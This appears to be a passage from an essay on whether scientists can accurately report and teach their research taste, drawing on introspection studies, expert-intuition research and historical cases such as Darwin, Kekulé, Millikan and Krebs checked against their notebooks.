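Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found it for jam and tea as well. Their participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed a swap but kept quiet out of politeness. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, later experiments found the effect even after accounting for attention, engagement and social pressure.

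These experiments show that people can give a false reason as fluently and confidently as a true one. They do not measure how often people's reasons for ordinary choices are false, because the swap misleads people who might otherwise have remembered correctly. The participants also had little at stake and had often looked at each pair for only a few seconds. A microbiologist who has studied two proposals would almost certainly notice if a colleague asked her to defend the one she rejected. But her fluency in defending the one she chose is not evidence that her reasons caused the choice.

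### Reasons that change the choice

Asking people for their reasons can also change what they prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to the JoVE guide to repeating the experiment, the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked the five jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a teaching video based on the experiment, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel give average correlations with the experts of nearly 0.6 for people who only rated the jams and under 0.2 for people who also analysed their reasons.

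Wilson and Schooler then had 243 students choose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons leads people to focus on criteria that are not the best ones and choose by them. Rating every attribute seems instead to make the options look more alike. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, the students took on whatever attitude their stated reasons implied, mostly for a short time.

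This complicates the report test. Suppose the microbiologist's colleague asks her to justify her choice, and the reason that comes to mind most easily is the benefit to patients. If she then ranks the day's remaining proposals by that benefit, weights fitted to those rankings will match her stated reason, even though she had been choosing on some other basis until he asked. A fair test has to use choices she made before anyone asked for an explanation.

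The loss of quality may not carry over to experienced scientists. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that analysing reasons changes people's attitudes most when they know little about what they are judging, and they note that such a change is not harmful in itself. Few students know much about what makes a good jam. A student who disagrees with the experts may also be right about which jam he enjoys, so the experiment shows that students' judgments moved away from the experts' but not that students misjudged what they liked.

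### Stated weights against fitted weights

People look much more self-aware in a recent test that compared each person's report with their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three of them, participants made 100 choices, each between two options described in a table of nine attributes. Two used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The other used real films, and at the end participants had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Immediately after the 100 choices, participants stated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

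Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of participants multiplied each attribute by a weight and added up the results, as earlier researchers had assumed everybody did. The rest took shortcuts. They based their choice on a single attribute, treated every attribute they cared about as equally important, or looked only at which option was better on each attribute and ignored by how much.

These shortcuts can make an accurate report look wrong. Suppose a renter cares equally about size and kitchens and notes only which home is better on each. If the homes always differ by four points on size and one point on kitchens, a one-point lead on kitchens counts as much as a four-point lead on size. A model that assumes she adds up weighted scores will therefore give kitchens four times the weight per point. When she truthfully says that the two mattered equally, the researcher will conclude that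 she does not know how she chose. Morris and colleagues avoided this by fitting six possible methods to each person's choices. In tests on simulated choosers with known methods, the procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

The average correlation between a participant's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two housing studies and 0.57 in the film study. Morris and colleagues had also described the housing task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty gave the lowest average prediction, 0.32.

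The other two studies tested whether an outsider could do as well. Each observer went through one earlier participant's choices, pressing the same buttons, and then reported what had mattered to that person, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. Participants therefore met the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977, which was to do better than observers, even though these observers knew far more than Nisbett and Wilson's had.

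Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the likely explanation but do not claim to have proved it. A renter may instead know from experience that she hates small homes. Nisbett and Wilson had already allowed for such private knowledge, which they distinguished from observing one's own mental processes. But participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the chooser in background did no better, which counts against the idea that choosers were relying on this kind of knowledge. The dispute matters for theories of introspection, but much less to a colleague who wants a true explanation, because either way the chooser can tell him something he could not have worked out as well from her choices.

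Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would be accurate. A scientist who is confident that she understands her own taste may therefore be no better at explaining it than one who is unsure, and the only way to find out is to check her account against her choices.

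Plunkett and colleagues made much the same comparison for language models.

### From homes to research proposals

About half the participants in the two housing studies used a single attribute, so they could report their strategy accurately by naming it. In the film study, only about 15% used a single attribute. Excluding these people lowers the average correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, so simple strategies do not account for the result. The film study is still the better guide to research taste, because more of its participants weighed several attributes at once and their choices had a small consequence.

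The experimenters had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Nisbett and Wilson had noted that their own experiments did not test the effect of alerting people in this way, and Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that it should help. Making 100 similar choices may also have helped, despite Ericsson and Simon's doubts about general questions asked after many trials, because a person who settles on one policy can remember it without remembering each choice. A scientist, by contrast, may judge a few very different proposals a year and explain her judgments long after she has forgotten what she was thinking as she read.

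The biggest difference is that the experimenters supplied the attributes. Every participant saw the same nine, with their values filled in, and only had to decide how much each one mattered. A proposal contains no such table, so the microbiologist has to notice what is important about it and judge how important it is before she can weigh importance against novelty. Morris and colleagues expect that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has spelled it out. They also warn that in choices about other people, participants may not want to know or admit their biases, and this applies to a reviewer who favours well-known laboratories.

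So a scientist can probably report how much weight she gives to the factors she knows she is considering, imperfectly but better than a colleague could guess. It remains doubtful whether she can report which features of a proposal she noticed, or what made her rate it as she did. Nisbett and Wilson thought people would be especially unaware of the effects of the order in which they judge things, and of contrast with whatever they had just judged, because these seem unlikely reasons for liking something.

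Suppose the microbiologist read the imaging proposal right after an outstanding clinical trial, which made it seem less important, and the relapse proposal right after a trivial one. She gave them 4 and 8 for importance. If she had read them in a different order, she would have given each a 6. With her fitted weights of 0.1 for novelty, 0.7 for importance and 0.2 for feasibility, the imaging proposal would then have won by 6.3 to 5.7. She could state those weights exactly and still be wrong about why she recommended the relapse proposal.

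## Studies of expert intuition and of attempts to draw it out

Most participants in those experiments had no special training in what they were judging. Experts have judged thousands of similar cases, and they often reach a verdict before they can think of reasons for it. Psychologists have studied such verdicts in chess, medicine, firefighting and poultry farming. Some have also tried to put an expert's knowledge into words that a beginner can use, which is what the teaching test requires.

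### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation leads the expert to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A chess master would thus see a strong move much as anyone sees that a friend looks tired.

The main evidence came from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider better moves than weaker players do, but not more of them, and that they can rebuild a position almost perfectly after a five-second look. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Shown about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, the master put 16 on the right squares at his first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When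 the pieces were scattered at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master lost his advantage, though later experiments found that strong players keep a small one. The master's general memory was therefore no better than the others'. He recognised familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, and someone who can remember five chunks of four or five pieces each can place 20 or more pieces.

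Chase and Simon timed the master instead of asking him what he saw, because they thought the process was too fast, and probably too far from consciousness, for him to describe accurately. They counted pieces that he put down within two seconds of one another as one chunk, and took a longer pause as the start of the next. They then looked at what connected the pieces in a chunk, for instance whether one defended another.

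If intuition is recognition, two things can keep an expert from explaining it. The first is that she may not know which cue she is responding to. This is the lesser problem, because somebody else may be able to find the cue. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that reliable recognition requires cues that somebody could specify, at least in principle, even if the expert cannot. A child who recognises dogs is responding to something about dogs, though she could not say what. Their argument counts against the strong reading of Polanyi, that nobody could ever state what a connoisseur responds to.

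The other problem is the number of patterns an expert knows. Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire. Even if someone described each pattern in a sentence, a novice might need as long to absorb the list as to learn by playing. The microbiologist may have the same difficulty if the relapse proposal seems promising to her because it resembles dozens of earlier studies.

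### Regular environments and good feedback

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, and Klein spent much of his studying experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions go right. They expected to disagree when they began writing *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that cues a person can identify have a stable relationship with what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

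Fire commanders meet both conditions, since a burning building usually gives signs before it collapses and the commander soon learns whether he read them correctly. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. An environment can also be regular but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

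Confidence does not help separate skill from error in any of these environments. Kahneman and Klein say that people cannot tell where their intuitions came from, and that confidence depends more on how consistent the information is than on how good it is.

Their paper does not discuss how scientists choose problems, but scientists seem to meet its conditions only in part, and feedback is the condition they meet less well. The microbiologist may wait years to learn whether a project she supported mattered, and if the fund rejects the imaging proposal, she will probably never learn what it would have found. Her verdict also affects the outcome, as the physician's hands did. If the relapse project is funded and produces a well-cited paper, she will count it as a success, although the imaging project might have done better with the same money.

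Some cues are probably regular enough to hold for decades. A study with too few patients tends to give unclear results whatever the subject. But cues to an original problem may stop working, as cues to a good stock do. If everyone in a field can see that a question is ready to be answered, somebody has probably started on it.

A scientist may also have skill in one part of research taste and not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. They cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among physicists, mathematicians and livestock judges but poor performance among personnel selectors and college admissions officers. When the microbiologist reads applications from people whose success won't be clear for years, her task resembles the admissions officer's. She could be excellent at telling whether a laboratory method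 will work, having seen the result within a week hundreds of times, and poor at telling whether the answer it gives will matter.

Experts' intuition about sample sizes did worse than a fully explicable rule that scientists already knew. Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked experts in research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various psychological experiments needed. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly, and Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to calculate the number instead.

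These conditions determine whether an intuition is any good, not whether anyone can explain it. If the microbiologist's long-range judgments follow no real regularity, she has no valid cues for anyone to draw out. A careful observer could still accurately explain what drives her choices, but the explanation would describe a habit.

### Copies that outperform the judge

Weights fitted to experts' decisions can replace the expert, and the replacement is often better. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the work of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted weights on the test's 11 scores to each psychologist's own ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and then used the weights to rate the patients.

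The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy's correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 copies were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. When the weights were fitted to only 86 patients and tested on the other 775, 72% of the copies still did better than their psychologists.

Goldberg explained this with an equation that other psychologists had worked out in 1964. It divides a judge's accuracy into four quantities:

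- *G* is the match between the judge's weights and the best possible weights, measured as the correlation between the forecasts that the two sets produce.
- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the outcome, meaning how well the best possible weights forecast it.
- *R*ₛ is the predictability of the judge, meaning how well her fitted weights forecast her own ratings.
- *C* is the extent to which she is right in ways that no weighted sum of the scores can capture.

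Her accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²). The copy follows her weights perfectly, so its *R*ₛ is 1, the second term is zero, and its accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ.

Goldberg's averages for the 29 psychologists were *G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. The copy's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's accuracy is the sum of two terms, 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 and 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. The total is 0.29, close to the measured 0.28 (averages do not multiply exactly). Whatever the psychologists saw in a profile beyond a weighted sum added about 0.05 to their accuracy, while departing from their own weights reduced it by 0.07. They believed that reading these profiles meant taking in the whole pattern of scores at once. They were partly right, but the gain was too small to make up for their inconsistency.

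Goldberg attributed the inconsistency to boredom, fatigue and distraction, which make a person rate the same profile differently on different days. One of his results supports this explanation. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists should also cancel random error, and the average had an accuracy of 0.35. A copy of the average did no better, at 0.33, because little random error remained to remove.

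Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected 259 such comparisons (249 in the version published in 2008) from 78 papers. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55 and their copies' was 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the second figure from the equation and note that only new cases can really test a copy. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier reviews of this kind did not properly correct for flaws such as measurement error, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

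A model fitted to a judge's decisions may outperform her without containing her knowledge. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes treats weights copied from a judge as one of several kinds that are not chosen to be optimal. In 1974 he and Bernard Corrigan had shown that even random weights outperformed clinicians, provided that each had the right sign. Much of the fitted model's success may therefore come from adding up relevant factors consistently. Goldberg doubted that fitted weights explain how clinicians combine information, though he thought they predicted clinicians' decisions well. He reported that in many studies a weighted sum had predicted a judge's decisions about as well as the judge's own repeated decisions would have.

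That is a strong result for the prediction test, because a colleague who had a psychologist's 11 weights could forecast that psychologist's ratings about as well as anyone could, without any explanation from the psychologist. But those psychologists received their information as 11 numbers. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the copy's advantage shrank when judges had to find the cues for themselves and when they had more expertise to begin with. Both conditions apply to a scientist reading a proposal. Researchers who have fitted models to scientists' choices have had to produce the numbers first.

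### Asking about incidents

Fitting weights requires a list of factors, and sometimes nobody knows what belongs on it. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter faced this problem when they studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses could tell that a premature or sick newborn was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how.

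Crandall and Getchell-Reiter then stopped asking for a general account and took the nurses through particular cases they remembered. These cases revealed cues and patterns that the nurses used. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A second study, with nurses at another hospital, confirmed the list, and the researchers turned it into a training programme for new nurses.

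The technique belongs to a family of interview methods called cognitive task analysis. Its users accept Nisbett and Wilson's point that people often cannot explain their decisions correctly, so they collect what the expert noticed in specific cases and infer how she decided, rather than relying on her explanation. This approach also fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people remember what they attended to better than they can describe their general methods.

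The nurses passed part of the report test only because somebody questioned them persistently. An interviewer who had accepted their first answer would have concluded that their knowledge could not be put into words. The evidence for the teaching test is weaker. Kahneman and Klein report that the training programme spread widely, but they give no figures for how much sooner its graduates recognised infections, and Klein's own company published the training guide.

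The microbiologist's colleague could use the same method. He would ask her about a proposal she once supported against the rest of the panel, including what she noticed first and what would have changed her mind. Suppose that in three such stories she mentions that the applicants had already collected their patient samples. This may be what makes a clinical proposal look sound to her, though she has never given it as a reason and he would not have thought to ask about it.

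Engineers who built expert systems, computer programs that apply rules obtained from specialists, faced a similar problem. Getting the rules from the specialists was often the slowest part of the work, and the engineers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The specialists may have had no rules to give, or the engineers may have been asking in the wrong way. An experiment on poultry helps distinguish between these explanations.

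### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but the visible differences between the sexes appear only about a month after hatching. Professional sexers can tell males from females when the chicks are a few hours old. They press open the chick's vent, the opening under its tail, and look for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. They sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy.

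*The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* repeats a story from Horsey's paper about a sexer who said of one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Sexers learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work. They estimated that they needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best.

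For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 pictures of chicks' genitals, on and off, for nearly two decades without working out what distinguished the sexes. The researchers asked Carlson to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they worked out for themselves that the bead was rounded outwards in males and flat or hollow in females. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed with the sketch.

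They then asked 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks to sort the 18 pictures into male and female. These novices got 60.5% right. About half of them then spent about a minute reading a single page that explained where to find the bead and what shapes to look for. When they sorted the pictures again, in a new order, they got 84% right. Those who had not read the page fell from 59% to 54%. Five professional sexers averaged 72% on the same pictures.

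The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. The correlation between novices and professionals in how often they got each picture right rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards, so the two groups had come to find largely the same pictures easy or hard. A page of text and drawings was enough to teach much of the visual part of the skill.

Biederman and Shiffrar note that the published pictures were meant to show rare and difficult types. Weighting them by how often each type occurs among real chicks raises the professionals' score to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. Both figures are still below the professionals' accuracy at work, probably because a sexer with a live bird can vary the pressure of her fingers and watch the bead change. The novices also did not learn to open the vent, and Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that they could match professionals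 on the job.

The experiment has other weaknesses. It tested only five professionals, four of them retired. The novices saw the same 18 pictures twice and knew that nine were male. They took the second test right after reading the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. It also doesn't prove that professionals use the rule. The sexers said they looked at the bead, but also that they matched each chick to one of many remembered types, and one had heard that each sex has more than a thousand types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers use this memory for the rare chicks on which the rule fails. The instructions may have taught only the simple part of the skill, which can be learned in a minute, and not the part that takes years.

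Even so, the trainees' lessons had not spelled out the simple part for half a century. None of the sexers interviewed remembered seeing a diagram like the one in the experiment, although schools for sexers had existed since 1934 and hatcheries paid sexers for each correctly sorted bird. For the common types of chick, the skill could largely be put into words, even though the sexers had not done so.

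Studies of how people learn to judge suggest the same. Karelaia and Hogarth found that learners improved more when someone told them how the cues related to the outcome. They found no evidence that it helped learners to know the outcome of each judgment or to be told how they had weighted the cues. The sexers had learned from outcomes, whereas the novices had learned from a description.

### How much an interview could get from a scientist

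Sexing chicks proved easy to explain because one contrast settles most cases. Explaining the nurses' skill took a list of cues, though one short enough for a training course. A chess master knows tens of thousands of patterns, and although an observer can describe any of them, no short text could teach them all. Research taste might resemble any of these skills, and different parts of it may resemble different ones. "Check that the applicants already have the samples" could turn out to be like the contrast used to sex chicks, while a sense of which questions a field is about to care about may be closer to chess, with patterns that also go out of date.

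Kahneman and Klein add that even players who could not find the best moves of a champion such as Garry Kasparov could see the merit of those moves when someone explained them step by step. So a master's explanation can justify a particular choice to a competent listener without enabling him to make the next one. The same may happen when the microbiologist persuades her colleague.

How much an expert can explain depends on the domain and on how much effort someone puts into asking. Carlson had looked at 55 million chicks, and he revealed his rule when two psychologists gave him a pen and some pictures to mark. Few scientists have been questioned this way about how they choose problems.

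Research taste is also harder to draw out because proposed cues can't be checked quickly against results. The nurses' researchers could check a cue against blood tests, and a hatchery can open a doubtful chick to see its sex. For at least several years, the microbiologist's colleague can't check whether a cue marks a good project, but he can find out sooner whether she relies on it by using it to predict her next recommendations.

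## Scientists' accounts of their discoveries checked against the record

Scientists often explain their choices in papers, memoirs and speeches, where no one questions them. Historians can check those explanations when notebooks or other records from the time survive. This is a kind of report test, but it usually covers one choice instead of a hundred, and notebooks are better evidence of what a scientist did than of why.

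### What a scientific paper leaves out

Scientists give reasons most often in published papers, but the British biologist Peter Medawar thought papers were the wrong place to look for them. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a talk for the BBC, Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because its standard form misrepresents the thinking that led to the work, though he did not accuse scientists of misstating facts. Authors report results as if they had collected facts with no expectations, then use a discussion section at the end to ask, as if for the first time, what the facts mean. Medawar held that scientists begin every experiment with an expectation about the result, and that this expectation determines which experiments they do, which methods they pick and which observations they count as relevant. The standard paper therefore omits much of what research taste consists of.

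Medawar blamed the misleading form of scientific papers on a theory he traced to John Stuart Mill, that general truths emerge from enough careful observation. He objected that nobody observes without prejudice, and that a generalisation contains more information than the observations behind it, so somebody has to guess it first. In his view, only the testing of the guess follows logic. He wanted authors to put the discussion first and to admit that they cannot trace how they reach their ideas. He offered no evidence about how scientists think, and presented his view as a hypothesis for later speakers to test. An author who followed his advice and opened with her hypothesis could still leave out why she chose to test it over others.

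Medawar's distinction between having an idea and testing it resembles one that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938. Aufrecht (2010) explains in *Values in Science* that Reichenbach used "context of discovery" for the way scientists actually develop a theory and "context of justification" for its rational reconstruction, an orderly version of the reasoning that supports it. Arabatzis writes in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery* that philosophers generally took discovery to cover producing hypotheses and justification to cover testing them. They left discovery to historians, psychologists and sociologists, since Reichenbach had written that "the act of discovery escapes logical analysis".

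Scientists choose a problem before any testing, so the choice counts as part of discovery, but choosing an idea to work on differs from having the idea. The microbiologist had both persister proposals before she chose, so she could compare them and defend her preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* lists what makes a hypothesis worth articulating and testing among the questions that discovery raises. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan gave this stage its own name, the context of pursuit.

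A stated reason for pursuing something also mixes two claims, one descriptive and one normative. *Reichenbach Falls—And Rises?* (2017) builds on the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that Reichenbach's distinction is most useful for separating questions about how scientists proceed from questions about how they ought to. When the microbiologist says she chose the relapse proposal because it would help patients, she describes what moved her and implies that it was a good reason. Records can provide evidence about what moved her even if nobody can yet judge whether her reason was good.

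A scientist can be wrong about where an idea came from or about why she thought it worth pursuing. Most of the famous stories concern the first mistake, but only the second is about her taste.

### Memories of a sudden idea

Charles Darwin wrote in his autobiography that in October 1838, fifteen months into his systematic study of species, he happened to read Thomas Malthus's essay on population "for amusement". Malthus argued that populations grow until scarcity cuts them back. Darwin already knew how hard plants and animals struggle to survive, and he says "it at once struck me" that favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones to disappear (quoted in Carr, 2017, *Malthus On Population*).

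The notebooks largely support Darwin on the timing. Some pages were missing until scholars published them in 1967. Herbert, in *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection*, reports that these pages show when he was reading Malthus and record his immediate response to the book's importance for his theory. The date was 28 September, so he was a few days off. Friends of Darwin's *28-Sep-1838* notes that he gave the wrong month and may also have misremembered how sudden the idea was.

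Historians disagree mainly about how suddenly Darwin's insight came to him when he read Malthus. The psychologist Howard Gruber worked back through Darwin's notebooks for *Darwin on Man* (1974). According to SuperSummary's description of his argument, the insight was the end of a long process, and Malthus's dramatic language only reminded Darwin of an idea he had long known. The Darwin Correspondence Project finds a sharper break, since Darwin gave up an earlier theory, based on reproduction, after reading Malthus. Both descriptions could be right, because Darwin had already been trying to work out how the number of living species balances the number of extinct ones, a problem Malthus could help with.

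Darwin allows for this when he says that he was "well prepared", but his account of the moment leaves out the theory he abandoned. The omission matters for research taste because taste involves choosing between alternatives, and Darwin recalled only the theory he chose.

August Kekulé's story is harder to check. In 1865 the German chemist proposed that the carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. Benfey, in a letter to *The Scientist*, points out that Kekulé explained where he got the idea only 25 years later, at a celebration hosted by the chemical industry. Kekulé said he had been sitting by the fire in Ghent when he saw atoms moving like snakes, one of which seized its own tail. Ball (2015), in *Chemistry in soft focus*, notes that this vision closely resembles one Kekulé claimed to have had on a bus about a decade earlier, and suggests that he may simply have known that people remember a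 good story.

In 1984 the chemist John Wotiz and Susanna Rudofsky questioned whether the dreams had happened. Ball repeats Wotiz's remark that dreams don't need footnotes, which hints that Kekulé wanted to avoid crediting earlier chemists. Other scholars defended Kekulé. One piece of evidence is a parody from 1886, four years before the speech, in which six monkeys seize one another in a circle. According to the encyclopedia article *August Kekulé*, some historians think it mocked a snake story that chemists already knew by word of mouth. If they are right, Kekulé did not invent the story for the celebration, though he could have invented it earlier.

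Whether Kekulé really had the dream makes little difference to why the ring was worth defending. Chemists could draw more than 200 arrangements of benzene's six carbon and six hydrogen atoms that obeyed the accepted rules of bonding, so the hard part was finding one that the evidence favoured. In 1872 Kekulé modified his ring because it predicted two forms of a type of compound for which chemists kept finding only one. Anyone could check that reason without knowing about the dream.

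No notebook could settle whether the French mathematician Henri Poincaré accurately described his own sudden insight, which he recounted in a lecture to psychologists in Paris. He had been working on functions he called Fuchsian when he left home on a geological excursion. In the version in *Poincaré on Fuchsian Groups*, he put his foot on the step of an omnibus at Coutances and realised that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing he had been thinking seemed to have prepared the way. In the longer passage at Quotewise, he felt "perfect certainty" and checked the result only when he got home.

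A dated manuscript might show when Poincaré wrote the proof, but not what was going on in his mind before he stepped onto the omnibus. By Ericsson and Simon's theory, he could accurately report that the idea arrived then, because he was attending to it, but not what had caused it. Poincaré concluded that long unconscious work must have come first. He also argued that the combinations of ideas that pass from the unconscious into consciousness are mainly those a mathematician finds beautiful. That would be a theory of mathematical taste, but he inferred it from the results of that taste, much as an observer would have to. His certainty about the idea was not evidence for it either, since, as Medawar later advised young scientists, the strength of a conviction has no bearing on whether it is true.

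### Records of what a scientist tried and kept

The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by observing charged oil drops. In 1913 he published results for 58 drops and wrote that they were "not a selected group" but all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. APS's *August, 1913* reports that historians and scientists who later inspected his notebooks found data on many more drops from February to April 1912. Caltech Archives reproduces the two notebooks, the only ones Millikan kept from the final experiments. The historian of science Gerald Holton drew attention to Millikan's remarks in them, which include praise for the beauty of a run and notes on whether to publish it.

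Scholars disagree about how serious this was. Elsewhere in the paper Millikan described the 58 drops as those on which he had made a complete series of observations, and the physicist David Goodstein argues that this qualifies the sentence about 60 days. According to the encyclopedia article *Robert A. Millikan*, Allan Franklin contends that leaving drops out did not change the final value but made it look more precise. Millikan reported the charge with an error of less than half a percent. Including all the drops would have made the error larger, though still under 2%. His measurement would still have been the best anyone had made, but other physicists might have found it easier to dispute.

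Millikan had been open about such judgments in an earlier paper. BBVA OpenMind's *Millikan, the First Physicist to See the Electron* reports that he marked seven observations with two asterisks as very good and ten with one asterisk as good, which Holton called an uncommon gesture in a scientific publication. Millikan plainly knew that he was judging his data, so the case is weak evidence on whether scientists understand their own thinking. It supports Medawar's narrower point that a reader cannot recover those judgments from the finished paper.

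Hans Krebs's account bears more directly on whether scientists know how they made their discoveries. In 1932 Krebs, a biochemist, published the cycle of reactions by which the body makes urea. He and his assistant had found that urea formed exceptionally fast when they added both ammonium and ornithine, an amino acid. In 1973 he wrote that they had come across this while measuring the rate under many different conditions. Five years later he got the laboratory notebook back from the assistant's widow and went through it with his biographer, Frederic Holmes. He told Holmes that they had tested all sorts of substances without any very specific ideas.

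In *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, Holmes explains why he doubted Krebs's account of how he came to test ornithine. The notebook recorded tests of only a few substances, mostly common amino acids, under varied conditions, and just before ornithine Krebs had been moving away from amino acids altogether. Holmes then found in the supplier's 1932 catalogue that ornithine was among the most expensive amino acids on sale. Krebs had a very tight budget and had not yet tried many of the cheaper ones. Holmes conjectured that Krebs had been following an idea Krebs remembered entertaining briefly, that one of urea's two nitrogen atoms comes from ammonia and the other directly from an amino acid. Ornithine would have been a natural thing to try because it carries an extra nitrogen.

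Krebs read this and wrote in 1980 that it had made him think repeatedly about his mental processes in 1932. He still believed he had tried ornithine with no particular hunch. In his book, Holmes left the matter open, because a small sample of ornithine might have been available for some forgotten reason.

Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave reasons that had not influenced them, whereas Krebs may have forgotten a reason that did influence him. Holmes suggested that a surprising experimental result can overshadow the short-lived hypothesis that prompted the experiment. But his reconstruction is also an observer's judgment of what would have been plausible. He had a record of Krebs's choices and had to infer the reasons, as someone reading programmers' Git histories must.

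Holmes met a similar difficulty with Matthew Meselson, who worked with Franklin Stahl in 1957 on how DNA copies itself. Meselson vividly remembered developing a film one night, seeing three sharp bands where there should have been two, and realising that he had mixed up his tubes and that the experiment would work. In 1992 he recovered the centrifuge log and the films. The log supported his memory of a flawed first attempt, but Holmes found no film with three bands. The two men discussed the discrepancy for three hours without resolving it. Meselson and Stahl had already admitted in a 1965 memoir that their second and third experiments went so well that they renumbered them 1 and 2.

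Holmes nevertheless found much of what scientists told him remarkably accurate when he could check it. His confidence weakened only when a colleague interviewed him about his own career and suggested a plausible reason why he had taken up the subject of one of his first publications. Holmes could not tell whether the reason was true.

### Reasoning caught on tape

Recording scientists while they reason avoids relying on their memories. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, following 19 projects. In *How scientists think*, he found that the weekly meetings, where one member presents recent work and the others question it, gave a fuller record of how ideas developed than interviews, laboratory books or papers. He taped these meetings and interviewed the presenter before and after. He picked projects that had just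 started or were about to, so nobody knew which would succeed. Of the four he followed in one laboratory, two led to discoveries, one failed and one made little progress.

Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, meaning cases where a scientist used knowledge of one thing to explain or change an idea about another. Forty were comparisons within the same organism, 57 were with a different organism, and only two came from outside biology. The scientists used those two to explain a point, not to form a hypothesis. One compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare. Dunbar suspects that the striking analogies in stories like Kekulé's may often have been used to explain an idea somebody already had.

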